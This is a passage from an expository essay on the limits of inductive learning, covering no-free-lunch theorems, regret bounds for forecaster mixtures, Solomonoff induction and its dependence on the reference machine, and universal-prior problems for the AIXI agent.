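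A meagre set can still be very probable, so this doesn't mean that success is improbable. If we toss a fair coin for ever, then with probability 1 heads will make up half of the tosses in the long run. The set of sequences with this property is meagre, because the second player can always add enough heads to move the proportion away from half. Belot notes in one of his proofs that every probability distribution over infinite sequences gives probability 1 to some meagre set. A countable set can also have probability 1, if someone is sure that the data come from a particular list. Belot's results have the advantage of not depending on how we weight the sequences, but for the same reason we can't use them to work out how likely a learner is to fail.

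If only computable sequences count, the sequences a learner succeeds on and the sequences it fails on are both countable sets, because there are only countably many programs. Both sets also contain a continuation of every finite record, so neither cardinality nor the usual topological comparison can distinguish them. Belot then asks whether a program could play the second player's part. If the learner is computable, a program can, because it only has to run the learner to find which digits the learner will get wrong. Belot calls the set of successes "effectively meagre" in this case.

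### Learners that may never answer

The diagonal construction works by reversing the learner's guess, so if the learner sometimes computes for ever without giving one, the program that should produce the sequence gets stuck. Belot describes a learner, from a 1975 theorem by Karlis Podnieks, that exploits this.

Given a record of n digits, the learner runs roughly the first log₂ n programs from a list of all programs. It looks for one that reproduces the record and gives a next digit, then guesses that digit. If there is no such program, it keeps computing and never answers. Each program can cause only one wrong guess, because that guess rules the program out, so the learner makes at most about 20 wrong guesses in a million digits. If the true sequence comes from program number N, the learner always answers once the record has 2^N digits. So on every computable sequence, the share of digits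 it fails to predict shrinks to zero.

A learner that may stay silent can therefore cover every computable sequence on the looser standard. On the strict standard no learner can, even if it may stay silent. The practical value of Podnieks's learner is doubtful. If the right program is number 100 on the list, the learner is guaranteed to answer only after 2^100 digits, or about 10^30. Turing's result about programs that never stop also means that nobody waiting for an answer could know in general whether one was coming. Adding a time limit and a default guess would make the learner always answer, but the diagonal construction would then work against it.

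### Learning from independent examples

In many practical problems, the learner gets labelled examples drawn independently from one source and has to label new cases from the same source. The source doesn't react to the learner's guesses. Even so, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* that no learner can handle every such problem. Hirata (2025) has since formalised the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* so that a computer can check the proof.

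NTUA's lecture slides, *No Free Lunch*, give the exact result. If the number of examples is less than half the number of possible inputs, then for any learner there is a source of examples on which some classifier makes no errors, but the learner has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more.

To see why, suppose the eight kinds of oatmeal bowl are equally common and the learner has tasted three bowls, leaving at least five kinds untasted. Averaged over the 256 possible cooks, the learner mislabels half of the untasted kinds, so its average error over all eight kinds is at least 5/16, or 31%. Its error can't be below average for every cook, so for at least one of them its expected error is 31% or more. With a million kinds and a thousand examples, the same reasoning gives 49.95%.

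The proof uses a uniform average only to show that a bad case exists, so it doesn't matter whether the cooks are equally likely. The theorem's figures come from the smallest case it covers, where the learner can see at most half of the inputs and its average error is at least 1/4. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, an average of at least 1/4 means the error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

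Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that every learner fails on some task where another succeeds. But the successful learner may ignore the data and always give this cook's labels. It succeeds because somebody built in the right answer, and it would do badly with most other cooks.

A positive result seems to contradict all this. The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977 that, as the data grows, some rules approach the lowest possible error for *every* source of independent examples with a fixed number of numerical features. One such rule labels a new case by a vote among the k most similar examples, where k grows with the data but becomes an ever smaller share of it. For example, k could be 100 with 10,000 examples and 1,000 with a million. This rule's error approaches the minimum of 20% on the hot, bright bowls that are tasty 80% of the time.

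The two theorems are compatible because Stone fixes the source and lets the number of examples grow, while Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David fix the number of examples and then look for a bad source. LORIA's *No free lunch theorems*, a teaching page from a French computer science laboratory, makes the same point, that at any given sample size even a learner that is optimal in the limit does badly on some source. With only eight kinds of bowl, for example, a learner can taste each common kind many times and remember the results, but with 40 yes-or-no features there are about 1.1 trillion kinds, and remembering them all is impractical.

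Luc Devroye showed in the 1980s that there is no general limit on how long this can take. Suppose an error curve starts at 6% and halves only when the number of examples grows a millionfold. For any learning rule, there is a source on which a perfect classifier exists but the rule's expected error never drops below that curve. The same is true for curves that fall even more slowly. So Stone's theorem establishes a form of complete coverage, for independent examples and unlimited data, but it doesn't specify how many examples will be enough. To guarantee a particular error after a particular number of examples, we need to assume something about the source.

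### Why a predictor with wide coverage must be complex

No computable learner masters every computable sequence, so Legg considers only the simple ones. He finds that a learner that masters every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n bits, again on the strict standard, must itself have a complexity of about n bits.

This follows from the diagonal construction. The program for the diagonal sequence consists of the learner plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the learner. A 500-bit learner therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 500 bits, and it can't learn to predict every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits.

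The difficulty is in mastering all complex sequences, since a simple learner can master some of them. For example, a learner that always predicts 0 succeeds on any sequence that starts with a billion random digits and then continues with zeros for ever.

Legg also shows that about n bits are enough. Some programs of up to n bits produce an infinite sequence, and others stop or get stuck. A learner that has built in how many of them produce infinite sequences can run all the programs side by side until that many have produced enough digits, then predict with one that fits the record. For n = 1,000, storing this number takes about 1,020 bits, and the rest of the learner has a fixed length. But no general procedure can work out the number, again because of Turing's result, and observing the sequence doesn't reveal it, so a designer would have to supply it from somewhere else.

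Legg's last theorem is that in any consistent formal system that can express such claims, once n is large enough, nobody can prove that any specific learner masters all sequences of complexity up to n. Suppose such proofs did exist for large n. A short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then output the learner it was about. That program would describe the learner using little more than the rules of the formal system and the number n. But we have just seen that the learner has no description much shorter than n bits. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, the limit is around 1,000 bits, about the length of a 125-character message.

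Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But he also proves that one short, fixed learner learns to predict every sequence for which some program produces the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. The learner tries all programs of up to n bits, giving each a limited time. Any sequence it fails to learn must be very slow to compute, since every program for that sequence takes at least 2^n steps again and again as n grows. At n = 100, that is about 10^30 steps, which would take 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

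So the theorem about complexity depends on including sequences that take an impractically long time to produce. If we exclude those sequences and put no limit on the learner's running time, Legg's short learner can learn to predict all the others. But that learner is also hopelessly slow, because it has to try all those programs.

### How much an improvement is worth

These results show that no computable learner that always answers can succeed in every situation on the list, provided that the list includes every computable sequence and that success means at least beating a coin toss in the long run. They also support the claim that learners, at least those that guess digits, can always be improved to succeed in more situations, but the added situations may be of no interest.

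The patched majority rule is an example. It handles 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, but gets half of its guesses wrong on 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Its own diagonal sequence is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which alternates after the first two digits. If we add this sequence to the list of exceptions, the next diagonal sequence also ends in alternation, and so does every later one. This happens because each diagonal sequence eventually departs from all the listed exceptions. From then on the learner uses the majority rule, and reversing its guesses evens out the zeros and ones and then makes them alternate. After a million such patches, the learner would still not have learned to alternate in general. Switching to "opposite of the last digit" after enough errors would deal with all these sequences at once.

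Some improvements are much broader. According to a theorem by Jānis Bārzdiņš, which Belot reports, a computable learner that always answers can master a class of sequences on the strict standard only if a single program can generate a list that includes them all. By a related result of Lenore and Manuel Blum, such a program exists if and only if all the sequences can be computed within some common time limit. So one way to improve a learner is to raise the limit. If we change the limit in Legg's short learner from 2^n steps to 2^(2^n), it masters strictly more sequences. But by the tenth digit, the new limit is already about 10^308 steps. Nobody will ever meet a sequence that needs this much computation, so the improvement has no practical benefit.

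Diagonal sequences can still matter in practice. Producing one takes little more work than running the learner, so if a learner is fast enough to be useful, its diagonal sequence is easy to produce. There is no particular reason to expect that sequence in nature, but an opponent might produce it deliberately. A spammer who has a copy of a spam filter can try different wordings until one gets through, which is a rough version of the same method. Retraining the filter on those messages may help, but a spammer who gets a copy of the new version can start the search again.

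Whether an improvement matters therefore depends on how likely the added situations are and how much is at stake in them. Belot deliberately leaves both out of the comparisons. To include them, we have to weight the situations and defend that weighting, as we did with the averaging theorems.

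## Guarantees measured against rivals

A learner can combine the forecasts of many rivals in a way that guarantees it does almost as well as the best of them, without any assumptions about the world. This is the strongest result in favour of the view that a learner can be optimised for every situation. The guarantee holds in each situation separately, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give each one. But it limits only regret, the gap between the learner's performance and that of its best rival, so its value depends on how good the rivals are.

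### How a mixture keeps up with its best member

Suppose 1,024 forecasters each state a probability every morning that the oatmeal will be tasty. We score them by log loss, so a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened loses log₂(1/p) bits. A forecaster loses nothing if it was certain and right, one bit if it gave the outcome a probability of one half, two bits if it gave a quarter, and infinitely many if it ruled the outcome out. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so a forecaster's total loss depends only on the probability it gave to the whole history.

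A mixture starts by giving each forecaster a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Its forecast is the weighted average of theirs. After each bowl, it multiplies every weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. Suppose two forecasters start with equal weights, and one always says 80% while the other always says 20%. The mixture's first forecast is 50%. If the bowl is tasty, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, so the next forecast is 68%. After another tasty bowl, it is 76%.

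The mixture's probability for a whole history is the average of its members' probabilities, weighted by their starting weights. If a member started with weight w, the mixture's probability is therefore at least w times that member's, so the mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the member. In the example, the two forecasters give three tasty bowls probabilities of 51.2% and 0.8%, and the mixture gives 26%. The mixture loses 1.94 bits and the better forecaster loses 0.97, so the difference is within the one-bit limit.

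With 1,024 equally weighted forecasters, the total difference is at most 10 bits, however long the history. Over 10,000 mornings, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit per morning. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves the bound in one line. The proof works for any forecasters and any history, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the next bowl.

The extra loss comes from not knowing at first which forecaster to follow. Suppose each of the 1,024 forecasters expects a different pattern of ten mornings to repeat forever, and one of them is right. On each of the first ten mornings, half of the remaining forecasters expect a tasty bowl and half expect a bad one, so the mixture gives each outcome a probability of 50% and loses one bit. After that, only the right forecaster is left, so the mixture loses nothing more and its total loss is exactly 10 bits.

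### Low regret without low loss

If breakfast follows none of these patterns, every forecaster eventually rules out something that happens, so they all have infinite loss, as does the mixture. The bound still holds because the mixture has done no worse than its members. The bound is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems for the same reason.

A forecaster's probabilities for all histories of a given length add up to 1, so it can raise one only by lowering others. Suppose we give half the mixture's weight to a forecaster who always says 50% and divide the other half equally among the 1,024 patterns. Over 1,000 mornings, the forecaster who always says 50% loses 1,000 bits whatever happens. The mixture loses about 11 bits in each of the 1,024 histories that follow a pattern and 1,001 bits in each of the others.

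If all histories count equally, the ones with a pattern are so rare that the mixture is on average almost exactly one bit worse than guessing. But it is never more than one bit worse, and it is sometimes 989 bits better. Anyone who thinks the chance of a pattern is more than 1 in 990 should prefer the mixture. Wolpert and Macready had raised the possibility of such lopsided trade-offs between search algorithms, and mixtures are a clear example in prediction.

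Log loss makes the guarantee easier to achieve, because a forecaster can hedge by stating a probability near one half. A learner that must answer yes or no can't hedge. If each bowl turns out to be the opposite of what the learner answered, the learner is always wrong, while at least one of the fixed answers "always tasty" and "always bad" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee, described below, fails for yes-or-no answers for this reason.

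Researchers in a field called prediction with expert advice avoid the problem by letting the learner choose its answer at random, with probabilities based on its rivals' records. The opponent may know the probabilities but not the result of each draw. On average, a standard method then makes at most √(n ln N / 2) more mistakes than the best of N rivals over n predictions. With 1,024 rivals, this limit rises from 186 extra mistakes in 10,000 predictions to about 1,860 in a million, but falls from 1.9% to 0.2% as a share of predictions.

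### Schurz's answer to Hume

Hume argued that nobody can show, without arguing in a circle, that methods which worked in the past will continue to work. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach aimed more modestly to show that induction succeeds if any method does. He proposed the rule of predicting that the frequency seen so far will continue. Sterkenburg reports that this proposal was ultimately unconvincing. Like the majority rule in the earlier example, the rule never learns to predict a simple alternation between 0 and 1.

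Gerhard Schurz applied the same idea to methods instead of events. His meta-inductivist records how well every accessible method has done, including fortune-telling, and gives more weight to the successful ones. Results on expert advice show that in every possible world, the meta-inductivist does nearly as well in the long run as the best of a finite set of methods. If fortune-telling has the best record, the meta-inductivist ends up following it. The proof is purely mathematical, so it doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past. Schurz then observes that scientific methods have so far done better than fortune-telling, so a meta-inductivist would rely on science now.

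The mathematical step is sound, but it only limits how far the meta-inductivist can fall behind over the whole run. It doesn't show that the method with the best record is likely to do best tomorrow. If every accessible method fails from now on, the meta-inductivist fails too. Schurz accepts this, because he claims only that meta-induction is optimal among accessible methods, not that it is reliable. His argument therefore gives us a reason to use meta-induction but no reason to expect the sun to rise.

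In his reply, *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-Induction* (2023), Wolpert accepts that meta-induction offers a free lunch. His theorems compare the average scores of two methods, so they leave out how the errors of different methods are related in each situation, which is information that meta-induction uses. But he denies that this solves Hume's problem, because for any two methods, loosely speaking, as many priors still favour one as the other.

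Wolpert also objects to the prior that Schurz prefers, which gives equal weight to each possible *frequency* of ones instead of each sequence. This kind of weighting made "same as yesterday" the best rule in the breakfast table. Wolpert argues that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict this prior. Even if he is right, the regret bound still holds, because it doesn't use a prior over worlds.

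So Schurz and Wolpert agree about more of the mathematics than their exchange might suggest. Schurz doesn't claim that any method is sure to succeed, and Wolpert doesn't dispute that a mixture can keep up with its members. They disagree about whether being as good as the alternatives is enough to justify a method. It seems enough for a practical choice, provided the alternatives include every method one could have used instead. A meta-inductivist who knows of only five methods has a guarantee relative to only those five.

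### A mixture of all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of every program that makes predictions. Infinitely many programs can't all have the same positive weight, so Solomonoff induction gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ). These weights add up to at most 1, as long as no program is the beginning of another.

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) describes an equivalent definition of Solomonoff induction. Suppose we write a universal computer's program by tossing a coin for each bit. Solomonoff induction gives each sequence the probability that the computer's output begins with that sequence. If we tossed a coin for each digit of the output instead, we would get a million zeros with probability 2^(−1,000,000). But if some 100-bit program prints zeros for ever, the computer will print a million zeros with probability at least 2^(−100).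 Solomonoff induction therefore loses at most 100 bits on an endless run of zeros.

The mixture bound applies to every computable rival. If a rival's program is ℓ bits long, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most ℓ bits on every sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that other inductive problems, such as classification, can be restated as sequence prediction, so the result applies very widely. It suggests that Solomonoff has arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference.

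A second bound depends on the source of the data instead of on the rival. Suppose the data come from a random source whose probabilities a program can calculate. On average, no forecaster can do better than one that uses the source's true probabilities, and that forecaster is a member of the mixture. The expected loss of Solomonoff induction therefore exceeds the lowest possible expected loss by at most the Kolmogorov complexity of the source, plus a constant that depends on the reference machine.

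If the complexity is 1,000 bits, and we ignore the constant, the expected extra loss is at most 1,000 bits over an endless sequence. If the source involves no chance, the lowest possible loss is zero. Each digit to which Solomonoff induction gives a probability of one half or less then adds at least one bit of loss, so there can be at most 1,000 such digits. If the source involves chance, a forecast that is 10 percentage points from the true probability adds at least 0.029 bits of extra loss on average, so the expected number of forecasts with errors that large is at most about 35,000. The bound doesn't restrict when these errors occur, so some may come very late.

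This covers every computable source in the long run. It still assumes that the world is computable, which might be false and which Sterkenburg calls hard to evaluate. The bound against rivals needs only the more plausible assumption that the methods people can use are computable.

### Why no program can carry it out

The mixture bound itself implies that Solomonoff induction is incomputable. If a program could calculate its forecasts, a slightly longer program could produce Putnam's opposite sequence by always choosing a digit to which Solomonoff induction gives a probability of one half or less. Solomonoff induction would then lose at least one bit on every digit, so its total loss would grow without limit. A rival that used the longer program to predict the sequence would lose nothing. This contradicts the bound, which limits how far Solomonoff induction's total loss can exceed the rival's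 to a fixed number of bits.

The obstacle is again Turing's result about programs that never stop. We can run all programs side by side and add a program's weight to a total whenever its output matches the record. The total rises towards the correct value, but we never know how much is still missing. A forecast for the next digit is the ratio of two such totals, so our estimate of it can fall as well as rise.

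Incomputability also protects Solomonoff induction from Putnam's construction, because no program can run the predictor and reverse its predictions. An opposite sequence still exists mathematically, and Solomonoff induction loses at least n bits on its first n digits. But by the mixture bound, a computable rival with an ℓ-bit program also loses at least n − ℓ bits on those digits. Solomonoff induction therefore predicts this sequence badly, but no computable rival does much better in the long run.

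Sterkenburg thinks this escape undermines the claim to universality. The rivals include only computable methods because people can use only those, and by that standard Solomonoff induction is not a possible method. The mathematician Leonid Levin later defined it within a wider class of probabilities, those that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. The probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to whole sequences belong to this class.

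Sterkenburg shows that no program can produce rising estimates that converge on Solomonoff induction's forecasts of the next digit. Suppose a program could do this for the forecast of a 1. We write ones until an estimate exceeds one half, then write a zero, and repeat. Each run of ones must end, because Solomonoff induction learns any sequence that continues with ones forever. The resulting sequence is computable, yet it contains infinitely many zeros that Solomonoff induction considered less likely than not. This contradicts the fact that Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence.

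Wider classes of learners don't solve the problem. Even if learners could consult a list of which programs stop, the diagonal construction would still work against them. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists. That seems right for methods that anyone could follow, but Solomonoff induction might still be useful as a standard for judging those methods.

### The choice of reference machine

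The weights also depend on the reference machine. For example, a machine could check whether a program begins with twenty zeros. If it does, the machine runs the rest of the program as an ordinary universal machine would. Otherwise it prints ten tasty bowls followed by bad ones for ever. This machine is also universal, but after ten tasty bowls, Solomonoff induction on it gives a bad eleventh bowl a probability of more than 99.9999%. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine allows any probability distribution over sequences of a given fixed length.

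In this example the choice does little lasting harm. Every ordinary program becomes only 20 bits longer, so the total loss is at most 20 bits higher than before. If the eleventh bowl is tasty, that rules out the artificial pattern, and the predictor then behaves as it would on the ordinary machine.

Program lengths on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant, because each machine can run a translator for the other. If we fix both machines and collect more and more data, this constant becomes negligible per digit. But Sterkenburg points out that if we choose the machines after the data are fixed, the difference can be as large as we like. For any two versions of Solomonoff induction, there are also sequences on which their forecasts never converge, even with unlimited data.

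The constant can also exceed all the data that a learner will ever have. Someone who eats oatmeal every morning for 80 years eats about 29,000 bowls, and a learner that always gave oatmeal a 50% chance would lose about 29,000 bits. Suppose an excellent forecaster's program takes four kilobytes, or 32,768 bits, on the chosen machine. The permitted regret against this forecaster is then larger than the loss from a lifetime of guessing, so the bound holds even if the learner only ever guesses. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) defends Solomonoff induction but lists short sequences and "constant fudges" among its problems.

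Defenders often answer the two main objections separately, saying that different machines lead to the same predictions as data accumulate and that programs can approximate what they cannot calculate exactly. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that these answers conflict. The convergence results apply to the exact, incomputable predictors, and two computable approximations may keep giving different predictions even when the source is computable. Convergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the choice of machine is harmless for a learner that anyone could run.

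Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of machine and time limit. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is therefore not useful until someone specifies the machine, and the reasons for choosing one machine over another look much like reasons for choosing an inductive bias.

### Counting what the learner already has

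In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues responded to the problem of machine dependence by proposing to measure a program's length on a machine that can look up everything the learner already has. They call this machine and its stored data the learner's information vantage point. For an AI system working inside a computer, the stored data might include its own files and a copy of the web.

The change makes many programs much shorter. A command that downloads *Hamlet* is much shorter than the play's full text. Similarly, a short program can fetch a programming language, a library of statistical methods and several datasets, then combine them into a modern forecaster. If the learner has access to a more suitable language, a program needs only enough bits to locate it. The four-kilobyte forecaster in the previous example might need only a short file name.

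A large store can contain information that is hard to find. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. One of those books would consist of next year's data, but directions to it would be about as long as the book itself. A store's usefulness therefore depends on the length of the shortest program that can point to the right information.

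Their main theorem, Theorem 3, compares Solomonoff induction from this vantage point with any rival, on any data. Apart from a constant that depends on the reference machine, Solomonoff induction's regret is at most the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what is already in the store. This extra information is the number of bits by which Solomonoff induction's loss on the data would fall if the store also contained the rival's code.

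If Solomonoff induction had the rival's code in its store, it could run the rival, so it would lose at most a constant more than the rival does. Without the code, it loses more than it would with it, by exactly the difference we just defined. Its regret is therefore at most this difference plus the constant.

This bound is tighter than program length. Suppose a rival's code includes a million random digits that contain no information about the data. Under the old bound, the rival might win by millions of bits, but the digits add almost nothing to the new bound. If the code instead contains the results of next year's 1,000 football matches, each recorded as a home win or not, the rival can win by up to about 1,000 bits, though nobody could write that code today except by luck.

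A second theorem limits how much luck can help a rival. If a short program generates the rival's code, even with the help of random numbers, the code's expected information about the data is at most about the length of that program. The chance of exceeding this by k bits is at most 2^(−k), so an extra 20 bits would occur at most about once in a million attempts. The main result measures a rival's advantage by how useful its code would be, so without the second theorem it would be close to a restatement of its definitions. The second theorem explains why people can't invent a rival with very useful code using only what is in the store.

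### How far the reply succeeds

The reply deals well with the objection that the constant may exceed a lifetime of data. Most of that constant came from knowledge the learner already had, which now adds only the length of a pointer. Hutter made a similar proposal in 2007, to give the machine all prior knowledge as an extra input. The newer theorem also shows which information in a rival's code can give the rival an advantage.

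We still have to choose a machine, however. Ebtekar and colleagues note that if the store is finite, we can build its contents into another universal machine, and their method is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. So they have given a reason for preferring some machines to others. They suggest that people agree on a basic machine that keeps the constants small, perhaps one that is easy to build from physical parts. This choice still matters a little, because the machine with the twenty zeros would predict a bad eleventh bowl even with a store full of cookery books.

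It also matters whether past data are in the store or in the sequence. If a sequence begins with a million tasty bowls, Solomonoff induction will assign a probability of nearly 1 to the next one being tasty. If those bowls are in the store and a new sequence begins, the probability it assigns to a bad first bowl stays above some fixed level, however many tasty bowls the store contains. This is because its regret must be limited against rivals judged only on the new sequence, including a very simple one that predicts a bad bowl first. Restarting also multiplies the total permitted regret. With a limit of 50 bits per sequence, the total over 100 separate sequences can reach 5,000 bits, while a predictor that treats them as one long sequence has a limit of 50 bits against the same rival.

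A better-informed rival can still beat Solomonoff induction. Someone who has phoned the cook, for example, may beat it by as much as the call revealed. Ebtekar and colleagues don't consider this a fault, because a learner can't be expected to use information it doesn't have. They add that comparing a learner with Solomonoff induction could help diagnose the learner's mistakes. For example, some image classifiers recognise water birds by the water in the background. If Solomonoff induction would do the same with the same data, the remedy is better data. If not, a better algorithm might help. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction to find out, so in practice the diagnosis would require an argument about what it would do.

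A more serious limitation is that the ideal predictor has unlimited time. Suppose the data are an encrypted English message and a rival's code contains the 256-bit key. By the theorem, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 256 bits more than the rival, because it can in effect try every key. A real learner can't try them all, so it may do no better than guessing, however long the message is, and its loss relative to the rival can grow far beyond 256 bits.

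### Whether simplicity is justified

Solomonoff induction favours short programs, and some theorists treat its success as a proof of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They argue that favouring simplicity leads to the truth because a predictor that does so provably learns the truth about any computable source. Sterkenburg examined this argument in 2016.

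He objects that the same predictors can also be written as mixtures of all sources in Levin's wider class, with many possible sets of weights. A mixture learns a source because it gives that source *some* positive weight, whether or not shorter programs get more weight. Reducing a source's weight from 2^(−20) to 2^(−1,000) raises the permitted extra loss from 20 bits to 1,000, which is still finite. The real assumption is that a program can at least approximate the source's probabilities. The argument shows that the predictor works when this assumption holds, which doesn't justify a preference for simplicity.

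A mixture over an infinite list of programs must favour some of them over others, because at most 1,000 can have a weight of one thousandth or more. Nearly all the programs must therefore have tiny weights. This limit doesn't determine which programs to favour.

Daniel Herrmann reached a similar conclusion about independent examples in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). Theorists had used a theorem to argue that a simple hypothesis that fits many examples is unlikely to fit them by luck. Herrmann proved a very similar theorem that, read the same way, would support a preference for *complex* hypotheses. As with the straight lines and the contrived cubics, the protection against a lucky fit comes from the size of the class, not the simplicity of its members.

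Ebtekar and colleagues concede much of this and replace simplicity with accessibility. They argue that short programs deserve more weight because they are the ones a learner could find, for example by typing at random. In their example of the unknown function, it is easy to write a learner that selects f(x) = x after the first observation. But nobody has an accessible way to single out the contrived cubic before seeing all three observations, because that would require putting equivalent information into the code.

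They also use this idea against Goldblum and colleagues' argument from the low complexity of real datasets. That argument needs a further inductive step, from those datasets to new problems. Accessibility avoids that step because it concerns the methods available to the learner, not the structure of the world. If the world does follow the contrived cubic, a learner that favours f(x) = x will be wrong about f(0), but so will any rival without inside information.

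This defence is better than the appeal to Occam's razor, but it defends a different claim. It gives a learner with unlimited computing power a reason, from its own vantage point, to use Solomonoff induction, without assuring it that its predictions will be good. A learner that people can run has a weaker guarantee. It can mix any finite list of forecasters and predict about as well as the best of them, but Putnam's construction still defeats it, however long the list is.

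## Agents whose mistakes cannot be undone

A mixture of forecasters can keep up with its best member because they all predict the same events. Whatever the mixture predicts, the outcome also shows how well each member predicted it. An agent gets less information because it sees only the results of its own actions. If it goes left, it doesn't find out what would have happened on the right. Even if it later learns that a rival made the better choice, it may be unable to undo its own.

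### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two identical doors, each of which locks behind whoever goes through it. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and the right door leads to a reward of 0 at every step. In the other, the rewards are swapped. We score the agent by its average reward per step, so the best possible score is 1 in both environments.

An agent that goes left has no regret in the first environment and a regret of 1 in the second, and an agent that goes right has the reverse. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1/2 in both. In general, an agent that goes left with probability p has an expected regret of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so the larger of the two is at least 1/2. More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent has seen nothing that bears on the choice. Learning doesn't help either,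 because the agent finds out which environment it is in only after its first step, when it can no longer act on that knowledge.

An agent whose mistakes cannot be undone is not guaranteed to do nearly as well as its best rival, even when the only rivals are "go left" and "go right". The agent's regret per step stays where it was after the first choice, whereas a mixture of two forecasters has a regret per prediction that shrinks towards zero.

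An agent choosing between two doors that don't lock behind it can try one and switch if it gets no reward, losing at most one step's reward. If the doors lock, the one it picks could lead to a trap, a state that the agent cannot leave and in which good outcomes are out of reach. To avoid traps reliably, the agent needs some information before it acts, such as a view through a window in the door or a designer's assumption about which doors are safe. Such an assumption is an inductive bias, and if it is wrong, the agent may get no chance to correct it.

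### A single score for all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, describes the set-up. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value V(π, μ) of agent π in environment μ is its expected total reward, with the steps weighted so that the total can't exceed 1. A common choice is to make each step count for a fixed fraction, such as 0.9, of the step before. The agent's intelligence is then

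Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. It extends Solomonoff induction to actions and is also incomputable. It uses a weighted mixture of environments to predict where each course of action would lead, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. Which of the two doors AIXI would go through depends on the reference machine, because that determines the weights in the mixture.

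Hibbard argues that the measure is of little use without some constraint on that machine. For any environment, he constructs a universal machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1". Programs that start with between one and n zeros followed by a 1 never finish. Running any other environment takes n + 1 zeros followed by an ordinary program. The chosen environment therefore has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than 2^(−n). With n = 10, an agent's intelligence is half its value in the chosen environment, plus less than a thousandth for how it does in all the others.

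He also questions whether short programs should count for more. In Solomonoff induction, programs are possible answers, and there is a case for preferring short ones, whereas in the intelligence measure they are more like exam questions, and the longer ones are often harder. But the list of environments is infinite, so the weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

Hibbard then proves an analogue of the no-free-lunch theorem for agents. His environments are deterministic machines that have a finite number of states and never return to a state they have left. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight. Under these assumptions, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards, or 1/2 if the rewards are 0 and 1. To prove this, he pairs machines that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. The agent behaves identically in both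 until it reaches that state, and it never comes back, so it can't use anything it learns from the difference.

The condition about never returning is essential. For example, there are four possible machines with a single state and two levers, where each lever always pays 0 or always pays 1. An agent that pulls one lever and switches if it pays nothing earns an average of 3/4 per step from the second step onwards. An agent that leaves a lever when it pays and stays when it doesn't earns 1/4. So even when the machines are weighted equally, an agent can benefit from experience if it faces the same choice again.

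Hibbard thinks the condition holds in the physical universe, because some irreversible process is always under way. But he adds that people still predict well by recognising similar situations, which is pointless under equal weighting. He therefore suggests drawing environments from programs of limited length in an ordinary numerical programming language. Such programs often respond smoothly to an agent's actions, as much of the physical world does. This is a reasonable way to make the score informative, but it works by choosing a weighting that resembles our world.

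### When an agent never tests its own fears

In prediction, a badly chosen reference machine did limited harm. The machine that predicted ten tasty bowls and then only bad ones was refuted by a tasty eleventh bowl. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent may never come across the evidence that would correct it.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" starts with any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), however foolish. It then constructs an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it. Suppose the reference machine gives this environment 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, departing from the policy then has an expected value below 0.001, because it almost certainly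 leads to zero reward from then on. If following the policy has an expected value above 0.001, AIXI follows it. While AIXI does so, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so experience never changes their relative weights.

One example is a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted digit. If the policy gets only every third digit right, it averages 1/3 per digit, which is far more than 0.001, so AIXI keeps to it and does worse than a coin toss. Ordinary programs are only about ten bits longer on this machine. A change of that size would add about ten bits to the total loss of Solomonoff induction, but it can ruin AIXI's performance for its entire lifetime. The effect disappears if AIXI cares only about the next reward, because threats about the more distant future then don't affect its choices.

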